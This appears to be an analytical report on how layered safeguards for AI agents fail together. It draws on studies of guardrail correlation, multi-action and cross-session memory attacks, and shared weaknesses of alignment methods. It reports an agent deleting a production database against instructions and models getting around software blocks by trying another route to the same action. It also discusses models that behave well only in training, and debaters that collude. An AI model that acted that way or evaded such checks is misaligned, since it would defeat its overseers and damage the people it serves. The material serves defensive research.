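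Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same difficulty with seven safeguards against attacks on a chatbot. Failures of the most similar pair had a correlation of 0.65. But two attack runs on the unprotected model also succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap between the safeguards was therefore already present in the unprotected model.

Adding a different kind of safeguard should help if two judges miss the same actions because they are the same kind of model, but it won't if those actions are hard for every method. In Yang's results, the rule layer caught 52 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, which favours trying a different method, at least for actions like these.

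### When every layer receives the same thing

Every layer in Yang's study received only the text of one proposed action. The study shows that rules and judges can make different mistakes about harm that is visible in a single action. Its most important limitation for composition failures is that it can't show whether either would detect harm that exists only across several actions.

Let u be the share of harmful cases that no single action reveals, and m the stack's joint miss rate on the others. If every layer judges one action at a time, the whole stack misses

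u + (1 − u)m

With m at 1.3% and u at 5%, the stack misses about 6.2% of harmful cases. Adding more layers of the same kind can bring m close to zero, but the total miss rate can never fall below 5%. Nobody knows u for a real agent, and tests of single actions will not reveal it.

The hotel company therefore has to compare its layers in two ways: how they decide and what they receive.

| Layer | How it decides | What it receives | Reply to the bereaved guest | Thousands of replies during the flood |
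|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | Rules | The draft | Misses | Misses |
| Judge of politeness | Model | The draft | Misses | Misses |
| Judge of how the guest would feel | Model | The post and the draft | Can catch | Misses |
| Hourly cap | Rules | A count across all runs | Misses | Stops most |

The first two layers differ in method as much as Yang's rule layer and judges do. The errors these two layers make on insults might well be independent, but both miss the reply to the bereaved guest every time. Only the second judge can catch that reply, although both judges work in the same way.

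*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven parts, including the model, its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with. Chu proves that a defence that reads data from only one part does nothing to detect an attack that affects only another part's data, because everything the defence reads stays the same.

Chu concludes that every part needs its own defence. Those defences may still miss a composition failure like the reply to the bereaved guest, because catching it requires at least one check that receives both the post and the reply.

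Checking a whole run can also miss attacks that span sessions. Chu describes attacks in which an agent stores harmful text in its memory during one session and acts on it in another, perhaps weeks later. The write to memory and the later read each look ordinary, and a trajectory check that starts afresh with each session would never examine them together.

### Layers that affect one another

Multiplying miss rates is also valid only if each layer behaves the same in a stack as it does alone. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded where each of 900 simulated attacks stopped in tests with three agent programs and five language models.

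| Outcome | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| The model refused | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack got past both | 27.0% |

The model fully complied with 325 attacks (36.1%), and the software blocked 82 of those, missing 74.8%. Because Han measured the software's miss rate only on attacks the model had let through, multiplying the two percentages gives the share that got past both safeguards, 27.0%, without assuming that they fail independently. The software wasn't tested on the attacks the model refused, so its miss rate on those is unknown. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so these percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

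The model's judgement and the software around it affected each other. One agent program added a warning to messages from other agents that the sender was untrusted. In one test with this program, the model refused all 20 attacks. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, 60% of the attacks succeeded, so some of the model's apparent judgement came from the software. The model could also weaken the software layer, because it often responded to a block by trying another way to do the same thing.

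A stack of safeguards can protect one model and make another easier to attack. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested a set of guardrails in simulated control rooms. The guardrails lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini by 16.7 percentage points in one setting and 11.1 in another, but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. One suggested explanation is that the guardrails detect formal action requests, while Haiku more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose. That would explain why the guardrails protected Haiku less, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them than without.

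Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six of their seven safeguards one at a time, leaving out the strongest, which stopped nearly all attacks by itself. From those results, they predicted that 47% of attacks would get through all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% did. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as they had predicted.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

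An agent's first layer of defence is its model's training, and developers often combine several training methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai checked seven methods for alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) against seven conditions that could make a method fail.

Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current practice. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system gives the ratings. In the third, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that the second and third methods have the same six weaknesses and that the first has five of them. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned to behave well only during training, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it.

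Other combinations look more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal states directly. It doesn't depend on a second system, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. The only weakness Dung and Mai clearly assign to both techniques is that good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations.

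This comparison is much weaker evidence than Yang's counts. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it consists of their own yes-or-no judgements, with no experiments or probabilities. Two methods can also share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. But the comparison does give a reason to ask, when one language model supervises another, whether both learned good behaviour in the same way.

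### False alarms add up

If any layer can stop an action, a harmless action gets through only when every layer passes it. False alarms therefore build up across layers, as errors do along a chain. Five independent layers that each wrongly stop 2% of harmless actions would together stop nearly 10% of them. The total is lower when the layers wrongly stop the same actions. A new layer that decides very differently from the others may therefore catch more harm but also interrupt more useful work.

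Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards on harmless requests, first separately and then stacked. The worst single safeguard led to refusals of 39% of the requests. Across the separate runs, 60% of the requests were refused at least once, but the full stack refused 83%. The stack refused more because some safeguards changed the text that the model or the next safeguard received, which caused refusals that none had produced alone. The requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals.

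Stacking defences can also do little harm to an agent's ordinary work. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences for an agent's memory on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Two never raised an alarm, and a third blocked 0.4% of messages. The fourth discarded 2.2% of the memories it checked. Because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A reviewer found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Even so, Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, and the full stack used only 4.5% more tokens. However, the conversations contained few surprises, and a missing memory might do more harm when an agent acts on its memories.

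### How the official advice compares

Advice on building agents tends to list layers without measurements of whether they fail together. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* names four: the model; a safety system of filters and monitoring; the application, which sets what the agent may do; and positioning, or how the company presents the agent to users. It warns that no single layer is enough. But the failures of a model and a model-based filter could overlap as much as those of Yang's judges. Positioning can make users more careful, but it doesn't stop an action.

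Some of the advice fits the evidence well. Microsoft considers the application layer decisive and tells developers to write the conditions for human review in code, so that the model can't decide whether it needs supervision. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, similarly separates hard enforcement by fixed software from soft enforcement, which depends on a model. She calls it "Pretty Please" when developers ask a model in its prompt to obey a rule. One agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Repeating the instruction would have added another soft layer, whereas an account without permission to delete data would have stopped the agent.

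Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the whole stack. For the hotel company, this means running every layer on the same test posts, including posts from grateful but grieving guests. The company would then count the harmful replies that get past all the layers and the good replies that any layer stops.

Microsoft also advises companies to build many narrow agents, each with few permissions. This limits the damage one agent can do, but it produces systems like Spera's pair, in which two individually safe agents can together leak customer records. The orchestrator, the program that passes work between the agents, has to check the combination. Microsoft already wants the orchestrator to enforce human review, so a developer could add a rule there that holds any outgoing email containing text from a customer's record.
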